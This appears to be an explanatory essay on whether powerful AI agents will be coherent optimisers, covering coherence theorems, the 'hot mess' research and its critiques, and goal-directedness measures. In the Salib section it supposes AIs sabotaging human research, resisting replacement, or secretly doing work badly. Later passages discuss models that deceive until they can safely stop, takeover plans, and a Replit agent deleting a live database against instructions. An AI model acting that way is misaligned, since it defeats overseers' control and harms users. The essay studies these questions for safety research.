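Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, an encyclopaedia entry that Yudkowsky helped to edit in 2015, claims more broadly that strong and general optimisation will have shaped agents with enough cognitive power to affect whether humanity survives. This could happen in two ways, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building a powerful agent may involve a great deal of optimisation from outside, or the agent may optimise itself once it is powerful.

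According to the entry, the claim would fail if developers created a powerful intelligence by running known algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, and then somehow stopped it from modifying itself or building other agents. The entry describes stopping it from building other agents as the harder of the two.

Yudkowsky gave the claim a probability of 75%. One reader would have put it above 95%, reasoning that nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by chance. The reader was puzzled by the exception, in which familiar algorithms run on vast amounts of computing power, because known algorithms such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network are already highly optimised. Yudkowsky's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much optimisation counts as strong. Modern AI makes this harder still, because developers do run familiar algorithms on vast amounts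 of computing power, but each training run is itself a huge search over possible models.

The Toyota Corolla is highly optimised but isn't an optimiser, so whether competition makes agents stronger optimisers depends on what developers select for. They increasingly select for agents that finish long tasks, because customers pay for finished work. An agent that makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1 step in 100 will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 1 step in 1,000 raises that to 90%. An agent that keeps undoing its own work will lose to one that doesn't, in training and in the market. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) lists working coherently over extended periods among the current abilities of frontier AI.

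The argument from competition seems to be the strongest part of the case, since it doesn't require an AI to examine itself or care about its own consistency. But it supports a narrower conclusion than Omohundro's. Customers want an agent that effectively pursues whatever they ask for, and they ask for different things. Competition for customers therefore favours strong optimisation within each task, but gives much less reason to expect an agent to keep one fixed utility function across tasks.

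### Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we cannot infer anything about how an agent will behave from the mathematics of consistent choice. The construction that makes a brick count as a perfect maximiser works for any agent, even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let the utility U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent always takes the action with utility 1, so it maximises U.

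The van swapper's choices can be shown to be consistent in the same way. Perhaps it likes to have B on Monday, A on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, and thinks the variety is worth £3. People often have preferences like this. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the holiday. So if we know only that an agent maximises some utility function over whole histories, we can't infer that it will seek power, or anything else in particular. Shah accepted that people will probably build goal-directed agents, but he argued that this prediction has to rest on facts about people and machines, because no theorem about consistency establishes it.

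In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) answers that an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out any other. She adds that consistency depends on how an agent's actions relate to its actual preferences, so an agent isn't consistent just because an observer can invent a utility function that makes it look that way.

In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. If the program contains preferences for better memberships and for more money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, those preferences give it a reason to change, and its developer has the same reason to change it. An observer could instead suppose that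 the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

Grace also argues that such repairs usually make an agent more goal-directed. For example, if an agent will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, a repair is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to produce an agent that most wants to perform one particular sequence of trades. The repaired agent wants much the same things as before and wastes less in getting them, just as a company with one chief executive achieves more than one that rotates three who disagree.

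She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture, people are still reliably inconsistent on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles for which the most common answers fit no utility function. An agent that has tendencies to behave in certain ways but no preferences might be under no such pressure from within.

Yudkowsky replies that almost any training environment that grades an agent on later outcomes will give low marks to strategies that go round in circles, so training removes them. This answers Shah by supplying the premise he said was missing, that the agent's choices depend on outcomes. One participant in the debate tested that premise with a story about schoolchildren who trade pretend shares. They don't care about winning and only want the screen to show funny numbers, so they pass up easy profits, and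 no theorem rules this out. Another participant replied that these children would soon run out of pretend money, leaving the market to anyone who traded sensibly. That reply is right about who ends up controlling the market, but it doesn't show that the children themselves will change.

### Thornley's objection that preferences may have gaps

Shah's objection grants that a capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, disputes even that. In the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, an agent counts as a maximiser of expected utility exactly when its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

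- Completeness: for any two gambles X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers a gamble with some chance of X, and otherwise Z, to one with the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
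- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

None of these conditions is about losing money. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the results that writers on AI risk had cited. He finds none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley argues that Omohundro's 2007 derivation overlooked completeness and continuity.

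Completeness is the weak point. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. An agent may have no preference between two things for two different reasons. It may be indifferent, as it would be between two pots that each contain $10, and then adding a dollar to one pot decides the matter. Or it may have a gap in its preferences. For example, it may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. A utility function can't represent this gap, because if it gave the egg and the album equal numbers, the extra dollar would make the agent prefer the egg.

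A gap can expose an agent to a loss. Suppose it has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It doesn't strictly object to either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that nothing forces it to. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album, so it has lost nothing by its own standards. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can see which offers are coming, the rule never requires it to act against a preference.

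A cruder rule, which allows a swap only for something strictly better, works in this case but fails in another. If the agent can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it will refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. An agent that knows all the offers can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole plans at the start and rejecting any plan with a strictly worse outcome than another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that the philosopher Petersen has since worked out a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump.

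Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. If an agent names a price for every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that the absence of cycles is weaker than the four conditions. Shah had already acknowledged that naming a price for every swap presupposes completeness. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

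Training might give agents complete preferences even though logic doesn't require them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers generally collect human preferences by making people choose between two answers, without letting them say the answers are incomparable. Every pair in the resulting data therefore has a preferred answer. Training a model on this data makes complete preferences more likely, though the model may learn only how people answer when forced to choose.

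Gaps in an agent's preferences probably don't weaken it much as an optimiser. One can represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where the agent strictly prefers one option to another only if every function ranks that option higher. If the courier software cared about time and fuel but had no rate of exchange between them, it could still discard any route that was slower and used more fuel than another. If the rankings by time and by fuel were unrelated, this would leave only about 16 of the 3,628,800 routes on average, and a random choice from all the routes would land on one of these about once in 230,000 tries. Thornley's argument defeats the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility, but software like this would still be a strong optimiser on everything its utility functions agree about.

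### Bales on whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

An agent might do better to leave an inconsistency uncorrected, even if it would expose the agent to a sure loss. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that immunity to money pumps has greater drawbacks and offers less protection than people suppose, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* endorses that conclusion.

A weakness does harm only if someone finds it and can use it. The van swapper, for example, loses £99 only if a leasing company notices its cycle and keeps making the right offers. Consistent preferences protect an agent from money pumps, but not from lies, threats or someone else's better knowledge of the stock market, which are the usual ways of taking advantage of people.

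Companies offer some evidence that competition doesn't always remove cyclic preferences. If three directors of the courier firm vote on the vans, and the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the same cycle that ruined the software. Yet boards in highly competitive industries still vote by majority, so either nobody exploits the cycles or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. Bales also notes that many animals come closer than humans do to satisfying the axioms, so greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater consistency.

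Making an agent more consistent has several drawbacks. Developers who work on making a system's preferences consistent could have used that effort to teach the system about finance. Exact maximisation of expected utility is computationally infeasible for an agent that describes the world in fine detail. An agent that repairs itself also faces a difficulty. Suppose the software prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and replaces this cycle with a consistent ranking of A over B over C. The new version would pay £1 to exchange C for A, which by the old version's preferences is paying to be worse off. Every way of breaking the cycle has a similar drawback, so it isn't obvious that an inconsistent agent should want the repair.

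These points weaken the fourth step of Omohundro's argument but don't refute it. Omohundro said that a system would repair its inconsistencies only if doing so didn't take too many resources, and Bales accepts that pressure will push advanced AI towards consistency, particularly in situations that it is likely to meet and that could cause serious losses. An agent that manages a company's purchases every day will probably stop paying for the same van twice, but it has little reason to settle how it would choose between gambles that nobody will offer it.

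An agent can also be consistent without being a strong optimiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that an agent with limited computing power might satisfy every axiom by giving up on scoring even roughly well on its original utility function. Software that always delivers parcels in alphabetical order of street name is consistent but nearly useless, while the divided board may run an excellent courier firm. Whether an agent wastes a lot of effort matters more to its strength as an optimiser than whether its preferences satisfy the axioms.

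### Salib on whether an AI would want to improve itself

Omohundro's system changes itself because doing so helps it achieve its goals. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks a capable AI would often choose not to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he extends the standard argument that a smarter AI with different goals would endanger humans, arguing that it would also endanger the AI that trained it. An AI that trains a more capable successor can't be sure the successor will share its goals.

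An AI that reuses its original training objective may still fail to pass its goals to a successor, because what a model learns to pursue may differ from what its training rewarded. Researchers trained an agent in a virtual world to open chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI that developers rewarded for making paperclips might likewise come to value bending metal. If it used the same reward to train a successor, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The first AI would then have created a powerful competitor for the world's metal. It would run the same risk if it changed its own parameters through further training. It also can't give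 a successor its true goals directly if it can't read them in its own network.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to be the easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI gains the abilities in the same order, it will understand the risk before it can do anything dangerous, and will wait. He predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. If alignment is easier than he thinks, AIs may improve themselves without fear, but humans should then find alignment easier too.

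Critics replied that many improvements carry little of this risk. An AI could move to faster processors, gather better information, build narrow tools, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib answered that such improvements are less likely to transform an AI's abilities. That may be true of its intelligence, but optimisation strength also grows with resources, as the example of the man with the abandoned bank account showed. An AI could therefore become a much stronger optimiser without changing the parts of itself that contain its goals.

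Waiting can also be the riskier choice. An AI might expect its developers to replace it within a year with a model that doesn't share its goals, and give itself a 10% chance of avoiding this. If it could build a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals, it would do better to build it than to wait. Competition also makes waiting risky, because if 99 AIs hold back and one goes ahead, that one may decide what happens next. Salib suggests that AIs could prevent this by cooperating, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research to stop people from building dangerous successors. But AIs that did this to protect their goals would already be strong optimisers, so his argument is about how much stronger they would become.

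The biggest problem for Salib's prediction is that developers don't need an AI's consent. When he wrote in 2024, GPT-4 didn't appear to be very good at machine learning research. By November 2026, Conitzer was describing start-ups founded to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one, and reporting that the leading AI companies were pursuing it too. In a small experiment as an ordinary user, he also asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tested many, apparently with some success.

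The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI would refuse to build a dangerous rival. It does show how much of the work an AI will do when asked. Salib acknowledges that humans might push AI past the human level themselves. If they do, an AI's reasons for holding back will matter only if it acts on them, by refusing the work or by secretly doing it badly.

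## The view that capable agents will be inconsistent rather than single-minded

Omohundro expects agents to become more consistent as they become more capable. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes instead that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour resembles the pursuit of a single goal. His main example is people, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on Earth yet want incompatible things, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. "Hot mess" is an informal term for someone this inconsistent.

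If machines follow the same pattern, a very capable AI that misbehaves will do so erratically. It may cause serious accidents, but it is unlikely to take over the world as a step towards some fixed goal.

### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

No agreed measure of intelligence or coherence works for ants, companies and computer programs alike, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. He recruited 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The instructions explained coherence in several ways, including how well the entity could be described as optimising a single fixed utility function, and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining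 behavior".

Sohl-Dickstein had one group rank living creatures, institutions and AI models by intelligence and a separate group rank them by coherence, without telling either group his hypothesis. In all three categories, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and he presented the result as a pilot study.

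Readers of the essay suspected that the raters had judged how easy each entity is to describe. An oak tree is easier to describe than a rat, so it seems more coherent, but an oak that needs water will never pull a lever to get it. The list of institutions is also skewed, because an institution can become well known by being clever or by being well organised, and those that are neither don't make the list. This alone would make cleverness and good organisation look opposed. The survey is therefore very weak evidence about how machines will behave.

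A more basic objection is that a muddled agent can still be dangerous. One reader rewrote the essay from the point of view of an amoeba that thinks humans are too inconsistent to threaten it. People kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. Anyone reassured by incoherence would have to show that it grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in agents' power.

Sohl-Dickstein had allowed that later agents could be less coherent but more effective. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has 10 units of ability and applies 80% of them coherently, while a later agent has 100 units and applies 40%. The later agent is half as coherent, but it applies 40 units to its goals instead of 8.

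### Language models as dynamical systems

There is also an argument for the theory that doesn't depend on the survey. It comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote and which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The paper describes a language model as a dynamical system, meaning anything with a state and a rule that takes it from one state to the next. A dynamical system, such as the weather, need not pursue a goal. A language model's state is the text so far, and its rule adds the next word or piece of a word.

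Learning to predict text doesn't make a model an optimiser. Developers have to train it to act as one and to pursue the goals they intend. Hägele and colleagues ask which of these two properties is more likely to fail in a very capable system. If a model goes wrong because it fails to act as an optimiser, it will behave inconsistently rather than pursue the wrong goal efficiently. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

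They add that optimisers of a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes a response from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training is nothing like a random pick. One of the paper's authors agreed, but replied that almost every interesting property takes hard work to train. Developers are already doing this work, however. The argument shows that learning to predict doesn't automatically make a system an optimiser, but not that optimisation is harder to teach than grammar.

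Hägele and colleagues also argue, correctly, that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Consistent errors build up as well. Suppose the courier software tracks the van by adding up its movements, and each leg adds a random error with a variance of 1 square metre and a steady drift of 0.1 metres to the left. After 10 legs, the variance is 10 and the squared drift is 1, so most of the error is random. After 1,000 legs, the variance is 1,000 and the squared drift is 10,000, so most of the error comes from the drift. Researchers therefore need to measure which kind of error dominates on long tasks.

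### Splitting error into bias and variance

To measure it, Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

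Suppose a delivery round takes 60 minutes. Software that estimates 70 minutes every time has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error incoherence is 0. If its estimates alternate between 50 and 70, they average 60, so it has no bias, a variance of 100, and an error incoherence of 1. If they alternate between 60 and 80, the squared bias and variance are both 100, so the error incoherence is 0.5.

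On coding tasks, where each software test either passes or fails, error incoherence is the probability that a randomly chosen failed test would pass if the model attempted the task again.

### What Hägele and colleagues found

The researchers mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025 and are now well behind the best systems. Each model made at least 30 attempts at every question. The tasks were questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

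The clearest result is that, for all the frontier models and kinds of task, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models think longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, divided at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence but about the same accuracy.

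This comparison shows that the question's difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes models erratic. A model may reason for longer on the attempts in which it has become confused. Consistent with this, when the researchers used the developers' own settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

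Model size had a mixed effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones error incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest questions, while those of Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than size did.

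Ensembling (combining several attempts) made errors more consistent. When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini to a science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as statistical theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.75. Averaging 32 attempts would reduce the variance to about 0.009 and the error incoherence to about 0.09.

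Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging many attempts is usually impractical for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo. A van can't drive 32 routes and average them, but its software can draw up 32 plans and combine them before the van leaves. The errors that remain will mostly be consistent ones.

Newer models are still inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks, such as web research, and on simulated customer service. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only a little. Agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

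These results support the view, with two reservations. First, a weak model can look very consistent. For a task that an agent completes in a share p of its runs, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores the maximum of 1. Second, they also count variation in the agent's sequence of actions as inconsistency, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. An agent can vary in this way and still be a strong optimiser, just as a driver can take a different route each morning and always arrive on time.

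### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the right objective was. The task was to reach the lowest point of a smooth four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. It curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent awkward. A hand-written program produced 20,000 descents of 4,096 small steps each. The researchers then trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to read the current position as a string of digits and write out the program's next step. The networks were tiny, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

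In the test, each network had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. Larger networks finished with less error overall, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Unlike in the other experiments, the variance here comes from differences between starting points. The networks always wrote their most likely digit, so the same starting point always led to the same finish. The larger networks were stronger optimisers by Flint's definition, because they ended up closer to the bottom of the bowl from a wide range of starting points, and only the make-up of their remaining error had changed.

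RobertM objects that the small networks missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, so their bias is no evidence about models that can reach the right target but prefer another. The training method also matters, because every example came from the program's own descents and the networks had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final result might teach recovery sooner.

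### Why a higher ratio can go with less danger or more skill

Error incoherence is the erratic share of a model's total error, so it can rise while both the erratic and the consistent parts fall. Suppose a model's total error drops from 0.4 to 0.01 while its error incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The consistent part falls 200-fold, from 0.2 to 0.001, and the erratic part falls from 0.2 to 0.009. The model now does what its developers want far more reliably, but someone who looked only at the ratio would think it had become more erratic.

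On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 60% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.6, and one that passes 99% of the time has 0.99. A rise in error incoherence with model size may therefore just reflect greater skill. Greater skill doesn't explain the higher error incoherence on longer tasks, because models did worse on them.

RobertM made a similar point in February 2026, imagining a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The paper's definition makes this model extremely incoherent, but it might still be able to pursue goals against human interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the same definition. RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of its experiments. *Another short critique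 of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion even if one accepts its definition.

### The authors' replies and the change of wording

One of the authors replied on LessWrong that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe what the team had measured more precisely. The author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website uses "incoherence" throughout, while the revised paper defines "error-incoherence". The team also softened its blog post, which had said that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" and now says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors.

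In a later reply, an author apologised for the hasty blog post but defended the paper. The author argued that RobertM's imaginary model would be much better to face, because any untrained goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. David Johnston, another participant, supported this by arguing that a very capable system with the wrong objective should usually know the best way to serve it, and would therefore fail the same way each time. Erratic failures would then be some evidence that the system isn't competently pursuing a wrong objective.

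Johnston's argument has exceptions. In some games the best strategy is to play unpredictably, so a perfect player's moves will vary. Deception is a more worrying exception. RobertM objected that the paper ignored models that behave well until they can safely stop. The author replied that such a model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. That is true once the model acts on its aims, but while it is still cooperating, tests like these will pick up only its unintended mistakes.

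The two sides disagree less about optimisation strength than their exchange suggests. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They expect the first gap and the variance to shrink towards zero as models improve, so the second gap will dominate if the training objective is wrong. In a later reply, the author also says that smarter models should act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. The view therefore gives reason to doubt that models will competently pursue goals nobody trained them to pursue, but it predicts that they will get better at pursuing the goals they were trained on, including badly chosen ones. This is why Hägele and colleagues want more research on reward hacking.

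### Three senses of coherence

*From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* blames much of the dispute on the word "coherence", which had several meanings. Leaving aside the consistent preferences that coherence theorems are about, it helps to distinguish three:

- Consistency across samples is how far repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome.
- Orchestration is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with how well they could.
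- Persistence is the ability to keep many steps working towards one result on a long task.

Sohl-Dickstein's raters probably had orchestration partly in mind. One participant in the 2026 discussion agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Someone who learns a few theorems from a textbook without connecting them to the rest of the mathematics they know likewise becomes more capable but less well integrated. Poor orchestration wastes some of an agent's ability, but it offers little protection, because a large organisation can waste half its effort and still overpower a small, efficient one.

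Persistence is the trait most directly relevant to the danger of a takeover. Any plan to gain power over people who are trying to prevent it would take many steps, and an agent that kept forgetting its purpose would fail. But the same weakness would stop the agent from completing a long software project, so developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, separates three ways an agent can fail. It may lose track of instructions it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post predicts that losing track of instructions explains most of the incoherence on long tasks. To test this, it proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent acts and seeing whether the mistake disappears. If the prediction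 is right, better memory would make many erratic agents persistent without changing what they pursue. The post predicts that changes to training will help with this in the short term, but will become inadequate for transformers as people tolerate less danger.

Consistency across samples has mixed effects on safety. If a secret plan needs 20 separate sessions of a model to act on the same hidden aim, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, all 20 will do so only about 12% of the time. But a harmful action that needs only one session can happen often even if the model is unreliable. A model that deletes a customer's files in one run out of 1,000 will do so about 1,000 times in a million runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The March post describes such accidents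 as the most pressing danger, because companies are rushing unreliable agents into systems that many people depend on.

Inconsistency between attempts also doesn't show that an agent lacks persistence within each attempt. One agent might wander aimlessly every time, while another might settle on a different goal each time and pursue it competently to the end. Both would have widely scattered outcomes, and error incoherence could be equally high for each because it compares only the results of separate attempts. Johnston thought the second kind of agent would be unstable, because if it lost track of its objective overnight, it might choose another the next day. An agent that keeps written notes could avoid this.

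## What tests of current AI agents show about goal pursuit

Neither error incoherence nor success alone can show whether an agent was pursuing a goal. A delivery van may arrive on time because it has good software, an easy round or good luck. Better evidence would be that the van still arrives on time when the roads change, on rounds where random choices would nearly always make it late. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that misses a goal may lack the ability to reach it or have the ability and not use it.

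### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it has a goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and is close to Yudkowsky's test, but the paper turns it into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer guesses a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and imagines a mouse that pursues this goal with some degree of skill β but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The imaginary mouse chooses each move with a probability proportional to e raised to β times the move's expected utility, the same formula Cross and colleagues use for an optimiser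 of power k. The observer then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves. Here β is log 2, or about 0.69, because at that value the imaginary mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's moves, minus the same figure for blind guessing:

(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

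A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

More choices allow higher scores. If the courier software picks each stop from the addresses that remain, the maximum is log 10 + log 9 + ... + log 1, or 15.1 nats. This is 21.8 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score for the best route. When a task has one best solution and the agent always finds it, the two measures give the same score.

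MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, a perfect agent's score for that goal fell, because more ways of moving now led to success. But when a program searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were the goal.

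An observer can always give a predictable agent the maximum score by assuming that its goal is to do exactly what it does, as in the brick example. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over outcomes rather than over the agent's own actions. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The measure can also miss a goal completely if the observer doesn't record what the agent is pursuing, so a low score is weak evidence against steering, even though a high score is good evidence for it.

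### How much of its ability an agent uses

The score for the mouse mixes skill with effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking what share of its demonstrated ability an agent uses when someone gives it a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

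In one task, an agent must build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose an agent measures well enough to average 17.4 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.6. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

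The researchers gave the agent parts of the task separately to find out what it could achieve. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, agents had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program randomly changed their actions or interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

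Most of the eight models fell short of their demonstrated ability on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its ability allowed.

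The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling down and the agent could rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score measures a fairly stable trait. But the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and all the tasks involved blocks. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, so a model that skips measurements may be trying to finish quickly instead of pursuing the tester's goal.

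This score measures how much of its ability an agent uses, not how strong or dangerous the agent is. A weak agent that does its best scores 1, while a far more capable agent that uses half its ability scores about 0.5 and may still have much more influence over outcomes.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well an observer's model fits a system.

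The main argument is that we can describe any goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a large margin. A system may also represent its goal differently from the observer. For example, a mouse can reliably find cheese by searching for something yellow.

They also point out that the usual models have a single agent making decisions in a world that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice race for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

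Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score has no meaning without a stated goal and a list of things to observe, and MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about their own measure. But an observer can often find out which description of a goal fits better by changing the agent's surroundings. If a mouse that runs to cheese still runs to the same spot when the cheese is replaced with yellow soap, "something yellow" describes its goal better than "cheese". Testers can't rule out every alternative description, but they can rule out the ones that matter most for safety.

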